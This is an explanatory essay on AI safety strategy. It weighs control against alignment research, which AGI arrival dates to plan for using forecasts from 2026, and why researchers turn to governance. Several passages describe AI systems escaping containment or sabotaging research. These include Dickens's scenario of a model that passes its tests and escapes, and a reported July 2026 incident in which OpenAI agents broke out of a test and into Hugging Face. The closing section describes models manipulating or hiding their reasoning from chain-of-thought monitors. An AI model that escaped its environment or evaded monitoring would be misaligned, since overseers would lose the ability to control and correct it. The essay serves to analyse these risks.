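| Later risk (*b*) | Gain in survival from control | Gain in survival from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
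| 50% | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 90% | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |

The more dangerous someone thinks superintelligence will be, the less they can expect to gain from surviving the first stage. Arb Research labels control a "worst-case" agenda, yet on these numbers control helps more when the later problem is only moderately hard. That changes if control also lowers *b* by helping people get good alignment research from early AI.

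Buck Shlegeris, one of control's main proponents, replied that control does aim to get useful research from an AI that is working against its overseers, although most past work dealt with the simpler problem of preventing sudden catastrophes. He also thinks control would reduce risk from systems somewhat beyond human level. He supports research on getting good work from AI that is not plotting against anyone, but considers it a separate problem. He thought Wentworth's argument was a poor reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research, because stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research seems valuable to him in almost any scenario.

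A commenter worried that getting more useful research out of AI would speed up the development of superintelligence as much as it sped up alignment research. Shlegeris replied that the same objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options, and that better trade-offs between safety and usefulness still seemed to him worth pursuing. Another commenter added that control speeds up superintelligence development only where a misaligned AI would otherwise have held it back.

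Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but not resolved it. Wentworth expects deliberate deception by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither had argued in detail against the other's view.

The case for control is stronger if the first transformative AI arrives soon, because people are less likely to have aligned it. But if superintelligence follows soon afterwards, people have less time to find mistakes in the research that early AI produces, which strengthens Wentworth's objection. A researcher who expects both has reason to work on control and on ways to tell good AI research from bad.

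## Which arrival date to plan for

A researcher who has settled on a forecast for AGI still has to decide which part of it to plan for. The most likely date may be one at which her work would make little difference. Each scenario should count by

weight = probability × leverage

where leverage is the good her effort would do in that scenario. Suppose she could cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if AGI arrives in two years, and by 0.5 points if it arrives in ten. The early date then deserves more of her attention even if the later one is five times as likely.

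People who urge others to plan for short timelines usually argue that work has the most leverage if AGI arrives soon, for two reasons. Few people work on the problem now, so each contributes more. AI is also more likely to take control from humans if AGI arrives early, so there is more risk to reduce. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, accepts both reasons and weighs others against them.

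### Three dates for the automation of AI research

The note's milestone is the full automation of AI research and development. It compares three worlds:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Takeoff is probably fast, few industries outside software have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreement exists. The AI safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but cannot spend most of the money in time.
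- By the end of 2035, an American project probably still leads, though perhaps a different company or a government one, and China has a substantial chance. Institutions have had years to get used to AI, and takeoff is probably slower.
- By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had twenty more years to understand the problem, but they may have little influence over whoever is building the systems.

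Some work clearly suits either an early or a late arrival date. Outreach to school and university students does little good by 2027, as does backing a candidate for junior political office who might hold senior office in the 2030s. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AGI arrives early.

Forethought divides the good that such work can do into two kinds:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

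trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance that no takeover happens

The multiplication matters because avoiding an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator or a war then ruins the future, and a plan to prevent dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over first. The usual argument for short timelines covers only the first term of the first formula.

If AGI arrives later, there will be more time for funding and the number of researchers to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold in eight more years. A slower takeoff would also give people longer to pay for AI systems that can do research at a human level, and buying more AI labour is far easier than recruiting and training people. But governments and other funders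 would also have had longer to notice the danger, so they might deal with much of it without the present community's help. There would probably also be less risk left to reduce.

Beliefs about alignment difficulty also affect which arrival date to plan for. Forethought accepts that today's way of building AI may be unusually safe, because models learn human values from human text before any further training. If timelines are short, superintelligence is more likely to come from this kind of AI, which is a reason to expect less takeover risk. Forethought still thinks the risk is higher on short timelines overall, because people would have put less money and effort into reducing it, society would know less, and takeoff would probably be faster. Someone who shares Dearnaley's confidence in language models could disagree with that conclusion.

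For trajectory work, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, the note tentatively favours planning for AGI to arrive around 2045. A takeover is less likely on longer timelines, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. The note leaves open whether people could improve the future more or less if AGI arrives later, since they would understand the problems better but have fewer connections to the leading projects.

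### What the future is worth on each date

In an appendix, two of the note's authors, Mia and Will, estimate how good the future would be if AI does not take over. They assume nearly all the value lies in reaching a "near-best" future and that any one of several failures would prevent it. For each failure, they each estimate the chance that people avoid it, assuming they have avoided the ones above it, and then multiply these chances together. In the table, Mia's figure comes first and Will's second.

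| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people thinking well and striking good bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
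| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

For the first row, Mia starts with the chance that one country gains a decisive lead over all the others. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of this and China 10%. She thinks a small group would then seize power in about 22% of the American cases and half of the Chinese ones. The combined chance of a seizure is about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045 she gives China a 50% chance of the decisive lead, and the danger from a Chinese lead outweighs the lower risk of an American coup.

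By these totals, the future is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one (29% for Mia, 54% for Will) and 55–90% more than on the 2045 one (93% for Mia, 58% for Will). Leaving aside how likely each timeline is, someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore favour 2027 over 2035 only if she could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more on the 2027 timeline.

The upper end of the second range seems to be miscalculated. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which makes the 2035 future worth about 75% more than the 2045 one. The correction does not change the order of the three dates.

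The other weaknesses are larger. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the third and fourth rows. The first row, which has the most explicit reasoning behind it, adds only 5% for Mia and 8% for Will. Mia calls her numbers in the other rows "illegible guesses", and Will is especially unsure about the fourth. Their estimates of how good the 2027 future is also differ almost fivefold, mainly because Will sets a much stricter standard for good enough values. That difference cancels out when each of them compares the two dates. They agree on the comparison, but this is weak evidence because Will borrowed at least one argument from Mia.

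The authors at first expected the longest timelines to have the best futures, but ended up thinking that a slightly different model, or the same one on another day, could put the shortest timelines first. They care less about these numbers than about the general point that the value of avoiding a takeover depends on what happens afterward.

### The same probabilities, different answers

A hypothetical researcher puts 25% on automation by the end of 2027 and 40% on 2035, ignoring other dates for simplicity. She thinks her work would reduce takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points if automation arrives on the early date and by 1 point if it arrives on the later one. She values a future without a takeover at 1 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2035, in line with Forethought's range.

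2027: 0.25 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.375

2035: 0.40 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.56

She should plan for 2035. Her leverage is slightly higher for 2027 (1.5 against 1.4), but 2035 is more likely by enough to outweigh the difference. Planning for 2027 would be better if she moved about 7 points of probability to it from 2035. It would also be better if she could reduce the risk in the 2027 case by more than 2.24 points, or if her work for 2035 reduced the risk by less than 0.67.

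In this case, 2035 would lead by 0.40 to 0.375 even if both futures were worth the same. Forethought's disputed estimate of the future's value widens that lead.

Two other people could accept her probabilities and values but have different opportunities. Their reductions in risk are also invented.

| | Risk reduction, 2027 | Risk reduction, 2035 | Weight of 2027 | Weight of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
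| Safety researcher already inside a leading company | 2.5 points | 1 point | 0.625 | 0.56 |
| Funder with a large sum to give | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.125 | 0.84 |

The company researcher can start today, and people with her experience are scarce on a short timeline. The funder would struggle to find projects that can use tens of billions of dollars within two years, but by 2035 he could have built new organisations or paid for large amounts of AI labour. Forethought therefore advises experienced people who can work directly on takeover risk to favour short timelines, and funders to favour dates nearer 2035. This means a funder could turn down a project that a researcher is right to work on, even if neither has misjudged the forecast.

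### Ord's case for planning across a range of dates

The example uses only two possible arrival dates. Most forecasters spread their probability over decades, and Toby Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that everyone should. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

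The spread is this wide partly because well-informed people disagree, and nobody has good grounds for assuming that all the others are wrong. Another reason is that each expert's own forecast is wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, has a reputation for short timelines. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ended after 2050.

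Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. People who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. They would be unprepared for an early arrival and would waste the opportunities of a late one.

He warns officials not to respond to this uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them not to wait for conclusive evidence, which will probably come only when it is too late for anything but a crude response.

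Governments and academics should therefore do more to prepare for an early arrival. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI safety make the opposite mistake and may be betting on an early date instead of insuring against it. By 2035, different companies may lead AI, its core technology may have changed, and voters may have strong views about it after years of job losses. Ord concludes that people should be less attached to plans designed for today's politics. They should also avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens by 2030.

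A later date also leaves time for slow projects that can have very large effects, such as founding a field or training students. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

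That 80% depends on Ord's forecast. Someone who gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years would keep only 40% of the book's value. The figure also leaves out leverage, but Ord adds that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now because so few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing late. He accepts a 1 in 5 chance of regretting the book for a larger expected benefit. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, which introduces an interview with him, lists choosing the plan with the least regret as a common planning error.

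### The reply that most people should still focus on short timelines

A commenter on Ord's essay agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They also argued that an early arrival would be easier to prepare for, because less of the world would have changed by then, and that most kinds of work could achieve more in that case because the risk would be higher.

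The commenter's best argument is that work for short timelines remains fairly useful if AGI comes late, while work for long timelines is less useful if AGI comes early. This difference can reverse the conclusion of the earlier example even if the probabilities stay the same. For example, if AGI arrives in 2035, work aimed at 2027 might be half as valuable as work designed for 2035, but if AGI arrives in 2027, work aimed at 2035 might be only a tenth as valuable as work designed for 2027.

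Work aimed at 2027: 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.66

Work aimed at 2035: 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.60

These fractions are invented, and changing them can change the result. If the early work kept less than about 40% of the value, planning for 2035 would again be the better choice. The true fraction surely differs between projects. A better test for deception might still be useful in 2035 if companies build AI in the same way, while a safety plan written for one company's current models might not. Forethought also thinks that short-timeline work can build a research community for later, but warns that people cannot postpone every long-term project without losing something. For example, a movement that takes ten years to grow has to start ten years before it is needed.

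Another commenter disputed Ord's claim that the safety community already prepares heavily for an early date, arguing that many people study problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve them if AGI came soon. The commenter thought short timelines make alignment research less promising and efforts to gain time more promising. So a person can expect AGI soon and still choose work that makes sense only if it comes late.

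### Dividing the dates among people

Oscar Delaney, who agrees with Ord about broad timelines, thinks people should specialise in different arrival dates even if they share the same forecast. He would have staff at leading AI companies and people in key government posts concentrate on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones. An employee may be able to change their company's safety rules this year, but a student will probably have little influence until the 2030s, so most of what the student can do depends on AGI arriving after that.

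Delaney similarly sorts kinds of work by timeline. A company's internal policy can matter on very short timelines, and American government policy matters on almost all of them. Chinese domestic policy and the policies of middle-sized powers matter more on medium and long ones. He also notes that someone who prepares for an early date can change plans if it passes, but someone who prepares only for a late date can't recover the lost time if AGI arrives sooner.

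Two of his considerations show how a belief about alignment difficulty can change which date to plan for. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in scenarios where AGI arrives unusually early and people have had little time to prepare, so work aimed at those scenarios can prevent the most harm. If catastrophe is very likely, people may survive mostly in scenarios where AGI arrives late, and extra effort aimed at those may be enough to avert catastrophe.

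Suppose an optimist and a pessimist give AGI the same chance of arriving by 2030. The optimist puts the risk at 40% on a short timeline and 5% on a long one, so work aimed at the long timeline can remove at most 5 percentage points of risk. The pessimist puts the risk at 99% on the short timeline and 60% on the long one. In theory, the pessimist has more risk to remove on the short timeline, but if no available project would make a difference there, work aimed at the long timeline offers more.

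### Forecasts in late 2026

Delaney's division still requires an estimate of how likely the early dates are, and the most closely watched forecasts changed sharply during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The term marks the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the AI Futures Project changed its dates only slightly and judged that AI was advancing at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

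By 10 November the group had shortened its timelines much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

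The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, had unusually deep access to the company. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

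Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated by simple extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. It would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the figure were 1.3 and AI caused the same share of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be a speedup of only about 1.2 times.

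Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways and got arrival dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, including its employees' own reports of how much AI helps them.

Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) draws on data about how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their actual work. Naam found that the tasks AI could complete there were much shorter than the famous forecasts implied. At an 80% success rate, the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. He used little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so he and METR mostly studied different companies. Their findings could both be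 accurate if Anthropic is moving unusually fast, or if AI can greatly speed up research without completing long tasks alone.

Forecasts by larger groups are later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050. The institute's own summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), makes that date conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining that 80% with the 50% chance implied by a median date gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

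TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reported that, as of early 2026, Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. On 26 July, Metaculus's own question list showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a lower standard. Both figures predate METR's report.

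| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
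| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | None | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Some of the spread in dates comes from differences in the milestones. AI could automate AI research years before it was cheap and reliable enough for most other work. But the second and last rows describe fairly similar abilities, so the gap between their dates reflects real disagreement.

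Recent forecasting errors give some reason to discount the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But forecasters who underestimated progress over those eighteen months may still be right that the last steps to AGI will be slow.

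A forecast also needs a milestone that suits its purpose. Lee complains that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to tell in a year whether it was right. Ord accepts some vagueness in his own milestone because it marks the date by which people need to have solved alignment or paused development. The answer to a precise question about replacing 99% of remote jobs might depend on the last few jobs reserved for humans on legal grounds, and those jobs hardly matter to an alignment researcher.

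The condition in the first two rows also matters for planning. If someone gives automated AI research a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and gives a 30% chance to a slowdown long enough to delay it past that year, her overall probability for 2027 is 42%. People who work to slow AI down are also trying to delay the arrival date they are planning for.

### How far a new forecast should change the plan

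In the invented example, the researcher should switch to the early date once she raises her probability for 2027 from 25% to about 32%, taking the difference from 2035. Lifland and colleagues are well above 32%. Zvi Mowshowitz probably is too, since in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50% but "not so far under". Ord would stay with the later date. In March he gave transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, and in August he told Robert Wiblin that his median was still 2038, though he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

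If the researcher accepted the new forecasts and put 50% on 2027 and 25% on 2035, the weights would become 0.75 and 0.35. But the estimate of 1.5 points of risk reduction was based on about two years of work, and by November 2026 only thirteen months remained. Planning for 2027 is now better only if she can still reduce risk by more than 0.7 points. Someone who already works on a leading company's safeguards may manage that, while someone who first has to retrain or find a job probably cannot. The same forecasts can therefore give the first person a reason to drop long projects and the second a reason to keep preparing for a later date.

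Mowshowitz rejects plans that fail if the crucial events happen in 2027, as well as plans that have no fallback if they don't. Few individuals can meet both demands alone. A funder or a large research group can meet them more easily by supporting people who prepare for different dates, although preparing for any one date becomes less attractive as more people do it.

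## When researchers turn to governance

A researcher who expects AGI to arrive before her work is ready can look for quicker work, or she can try to delay AGI. Delaying it is a task for governance. But researchers also turn to governance when they are optimistic about alignment. Three different beliefs can lead them there:

- Alignment is too hard to solve in the time left, so people need more time.
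- Alignment is easy, so the larger danger is what people will do with AI that obeys them.
- Alignment is manageable, but developers may not do the work.

These beliefs support different policies. Someone who sees no hope of solving alignment on the current schedule wants development to stop. Someone who fears a dictator with an obedient AI may care more about who controls the systems than about when they arrive. Someone who distrusts developers may be content with safety rules that a regulator enforces.

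### When alignment looks too hard for the time left

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, spent most of its history on foundational theory. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* it reported that the main research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, so it put policy and communication ahead of research. Its main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In September 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the same case to the public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

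MIRI turned to governance after it lost confidence that alignment research could finish before AGI arrived. It had also found the public and policymakers more willing to listen after the release of ChatGPT. A new view of alignment's difficulty does not explain the change, because MIRI had long expected alignment to be hard.

How hard someone thinks alignment is still affects how much delay they ask for. In the invented figures below, each row gives the chance that people solve alignment within a given number of years.

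| | 3 years | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Moderately hard | 30% | 55% | 90% |
| Very hard | 1% | 2% | 30% |

A two-year delay adds 25 percentage points if alignment is moderately hard, but only 5 if it is fairly easy and 1 if it is very hard. A researcher who is sure alignment is very hard therefore has little reason to want a short slowdown. She needs a delay of decades, or a halt with no fixed end, which is roughly what MIRI wants.

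Others have proposed long delays too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, collected more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare. They propose slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would be worthwhile even if alignment turned out to be easy.

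### When people become the main danger

If developers can reliably make AI do what they intend, the outcome depends on what they intend and on who else can use the system. In *Buck's Shortform*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two dangers that remain in that case. The first is misuse, especially where attack is easier than defence. A company can reduce it by training models to refuse requests that could lead to catastrophe and making those refusals harder to get around. The second is that people who are already powerful gain an advantage nobody can challenge. A head of government might use AI to seize full control and keep it through surveillance that is impossible today, or the chief executive of an AI company might become a dictator.

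Refusal training does little about the second danger if the person seizing power also decides how the model is trained. Better alignment could even make a coup easier. A coup today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part, and an obedient AI could replace them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a similar worry in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He expects that a few people operating a large computer will be able to do what once took thousands of experts.

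Forethought's figures show how this can change someone's priorities. One of its two estimates puts the chance of a small group seizing power at about 24% if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 and AI does not take over. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks AI has a 5% chance of taking over would put the risk from the small group at about 23%. She would have good reason to work on preventing coups, even if she enjoys alignment research.

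Someone who believes alignment is easy must also decide what developers should align AI to. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* imagined rival groups, such as the American government, the Chinese government and a few technology billionaires, each with a superintelligence that accepts corrections only from its own group. The commenter thought this would invite conflict, and preferred AI that understands human ethics well enough to see why it should defuse conflicts. Another commenter worried that developers might define the values slightly wrong and that such an AI would then resist correction. An AI that accepts its group's corrections is safer against technical mistakes but relies more on good government.

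Remedies can also conflict. If only a few trusted companies hold the most capable models, fewer criminals can use them, but those companies become more powerful. Wider access has the opposite effects. Researchers working on this problem have to judge which danger is larger, and they can't determine that from alignment results.

Time still matters to people who take this route, because institutions adapt slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks and serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, alongside loss of control. If AGI arrived later, governments would have more time to help people who lose their jobs, whether or not alignment is solved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly suggested in July 2026 pacing development so that society has time "to harden around these new capability levels"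 (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

### When developers could solve the problem but may not

At the easy end of Olah's scale, developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. Hubinger thinks they are "very much up to that challenge", though he adds that they could fail and that failure would be particularly embarrassing. Dickens disagrees, and he begins his argument with the history of the steam engine.

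Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle, which had no brakes because no earlier steam device had needed them. He is said to have crashed it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing all about pumps, if any serious mistake would kill them. They would probably fail, even though the problem would be no harder than it was for Cugnot.

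He describes two ways in which people could die even though alignment is this easy:

1. A developer aligns a model that is nearly powerful enough to kill everyone, and then scales it up. The methods fail on the new model. A little experimenting would fix them, but the new model passes the tests, gets out of its secure environment and leaves no time for it.
2. A developer knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work, because a competitor might win or because the chief executive wants power.

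In the first case, the developer is careful and fails anyway. Only the second failure comes entirely from the developer's choices. A careful developer in the lead could prevent it, but Dickens thinks no leading company has credibly shown that it would do the right thing.

Commenters questioned whether the first case belongs in an easy world. One wrote that a charitable reading of Olah's scale already counts this sort of failure as part of the difficulty. On that reading, someone who thinks alignment works on weaker systems and then fails on stronger ones would rate alignment as harder than the steam engine. Another commenter argued that companies will train many smaller models of much the same design before a superintelligence, and that new catastrophic problems could appear at any step, even if one isn't likely at every step.

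The objection matters because most of Dickens's pessimism depends on the first case. If alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, he puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10%. He calls this "ludicrously high", but it is too low to support his title's claim that people would likely die. His disagreement with Hubinger is therefore partly about the technical question of whether the methods carry over. Even so, a 10% chance of extinction in the most favourable case would be a strong argument for regulation.

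Using an aligned AI to solve the rest of the problem does not fully reassure him either. If alignment is easy, he worries less that the AI will face a task it can't do. But nobody has tried the method, a failure could kill everyone, and the more work people hand over, the harder it becomes to tell whether that work is going well. A commenter replied that most alignment researchers would agree the risk of this plan is unacceptably high, but that an unacceptable risk can still be well below 50%.

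According to Transformer, the AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks people can build safe, aligned AI but companies will not do so without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the standards for nuclear reactors. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A millionfold improvement would reduce that to 1 in 4 million, which is much safer than a company needs to be to outdo its competitors.

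People who hold this view can still do technical research. If developers aren't using alignment methods, a test that regulators can apply may do more good than a better method. Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023) lists alignment research alongside three other kinds of work: standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. He thought people concerned about existential risk were neglecting standards and security, and he knew that many of his readers considered even careful AI projects harmful.

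### Greenblatt's plans and political will

Greenblatt adds a third variable, political will, to difficulty and time. He uses it to rank scenarios, which he calls Plans A to E. In Plans A to C, someone secures a stated amount of time to continue safety work without a competitor catching up.

| Plan | Who secures time | Time for safety work | What the safety work looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive research and a slow, controlled takeoff |
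| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated effort on safety |
| C | The leading AI company, by using its lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | Nobody; a small team works inside a company with little interest | No protected period | Getting research out of AI with limited computing power, and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe |
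| E | Nobody; there is almost no dedicated effort | None | Building political will |

A researcher should work on different things under different plans, even if her view of alignment stays the same. Suppose she has a theory project that needs four years and a new training method that needs eighteen months. Plan A leaves time for both. Plan B leaves time for the training method if the lead lasts long enough, and Plan C leaves time for neither unless she starts well before the lead comes into use. Under Plan D, she also has to ask for computing power. A cheap safeguard that ten people can run is worth more there than a better one that delays a product, because the company will refuse the better one.

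*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a technical strategy for a Plan C scenario, in which a responsible company leads and its managers accept very costly measures, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Even this scenario assumes quite a lot, so a researcher who designs a safety plan around that pause should also ask what parts of the plan would still work if the managers changed their minds.

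Greenblatt estimates takeover risk at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E, which suggests that political will matters at least as much as technical skill. He has written that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". He concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, rather than all moving into diplomacy, and he emphasises the staff and leaders of AI companies.

Weighting by probability and leverage explains how both can be reasonable. Suppose Plan D has a 50% chance of describing the real situation (an invented figure). Technical work that cuts takeover risk under Plan D by 5 percentage points then lowers overall risk by 2.5 points. The risk is 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, so moving 1 point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers overall risk by 0.68 points. Political work would have to move nearly 4 points to match the technical work.

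A diplomat or a well-known scientist might manage that, but most researchers could not. The comparison also attributes the gap between 7% and 75% to political will. Some of the gap may come from other differences between a world that would cooperate and one that would not, such as how obvious the danger had become. If so, creating political will would achieve less than the figures suggest.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

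When Greenblatt published his plans in October 2025, strong political will was mostly hypothetical. In 2026, some AI company leaders began to ask for it.

In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was doing a growing share of the company's development work. If that trend goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without people. Anthropic said this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for. It wanted the world to have the option to slow or briefly pause development so that society and alignment research could keep up.

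In July 2026 about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing that progress. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Olah, as well as Leike and Barak, who disagree about whether AI can automate alignment research.

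The wording made that breadth possible. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories ask for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now, and need not endorse a particular view of the danger. A signature therefore shows that someone takes fast progress seriously, but it is little evidence of how hard they think alignment is.

In the same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its development afterwards, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast it could safely go.

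Pachocki's essay of 6 September gives the most detailed technical reasons for slowing down. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do the task it was given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict. He worries most about value alignment in the long run, and sees weaknesses in both main ways of training it.

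One approach is to reward behaviour that fits a written set of rules. This works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people, yet broke out of their assigned task in other ways. Another approach is to build on the good character a model can learn from human text. Enough later training on very hard goals can erode that character, because the model learns to adapt its decent-sounding reasoning to favour whatever achieves the goal.

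To catch such failures, OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning. It tries not to train on that reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
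- They can do more without writing anything down.

He thinks researchers may be able to fix some of this, for example with monitors that also read the network's internal activity, and he reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he strongly expects progress to continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he doubts that alignment will improve enough to keep up. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

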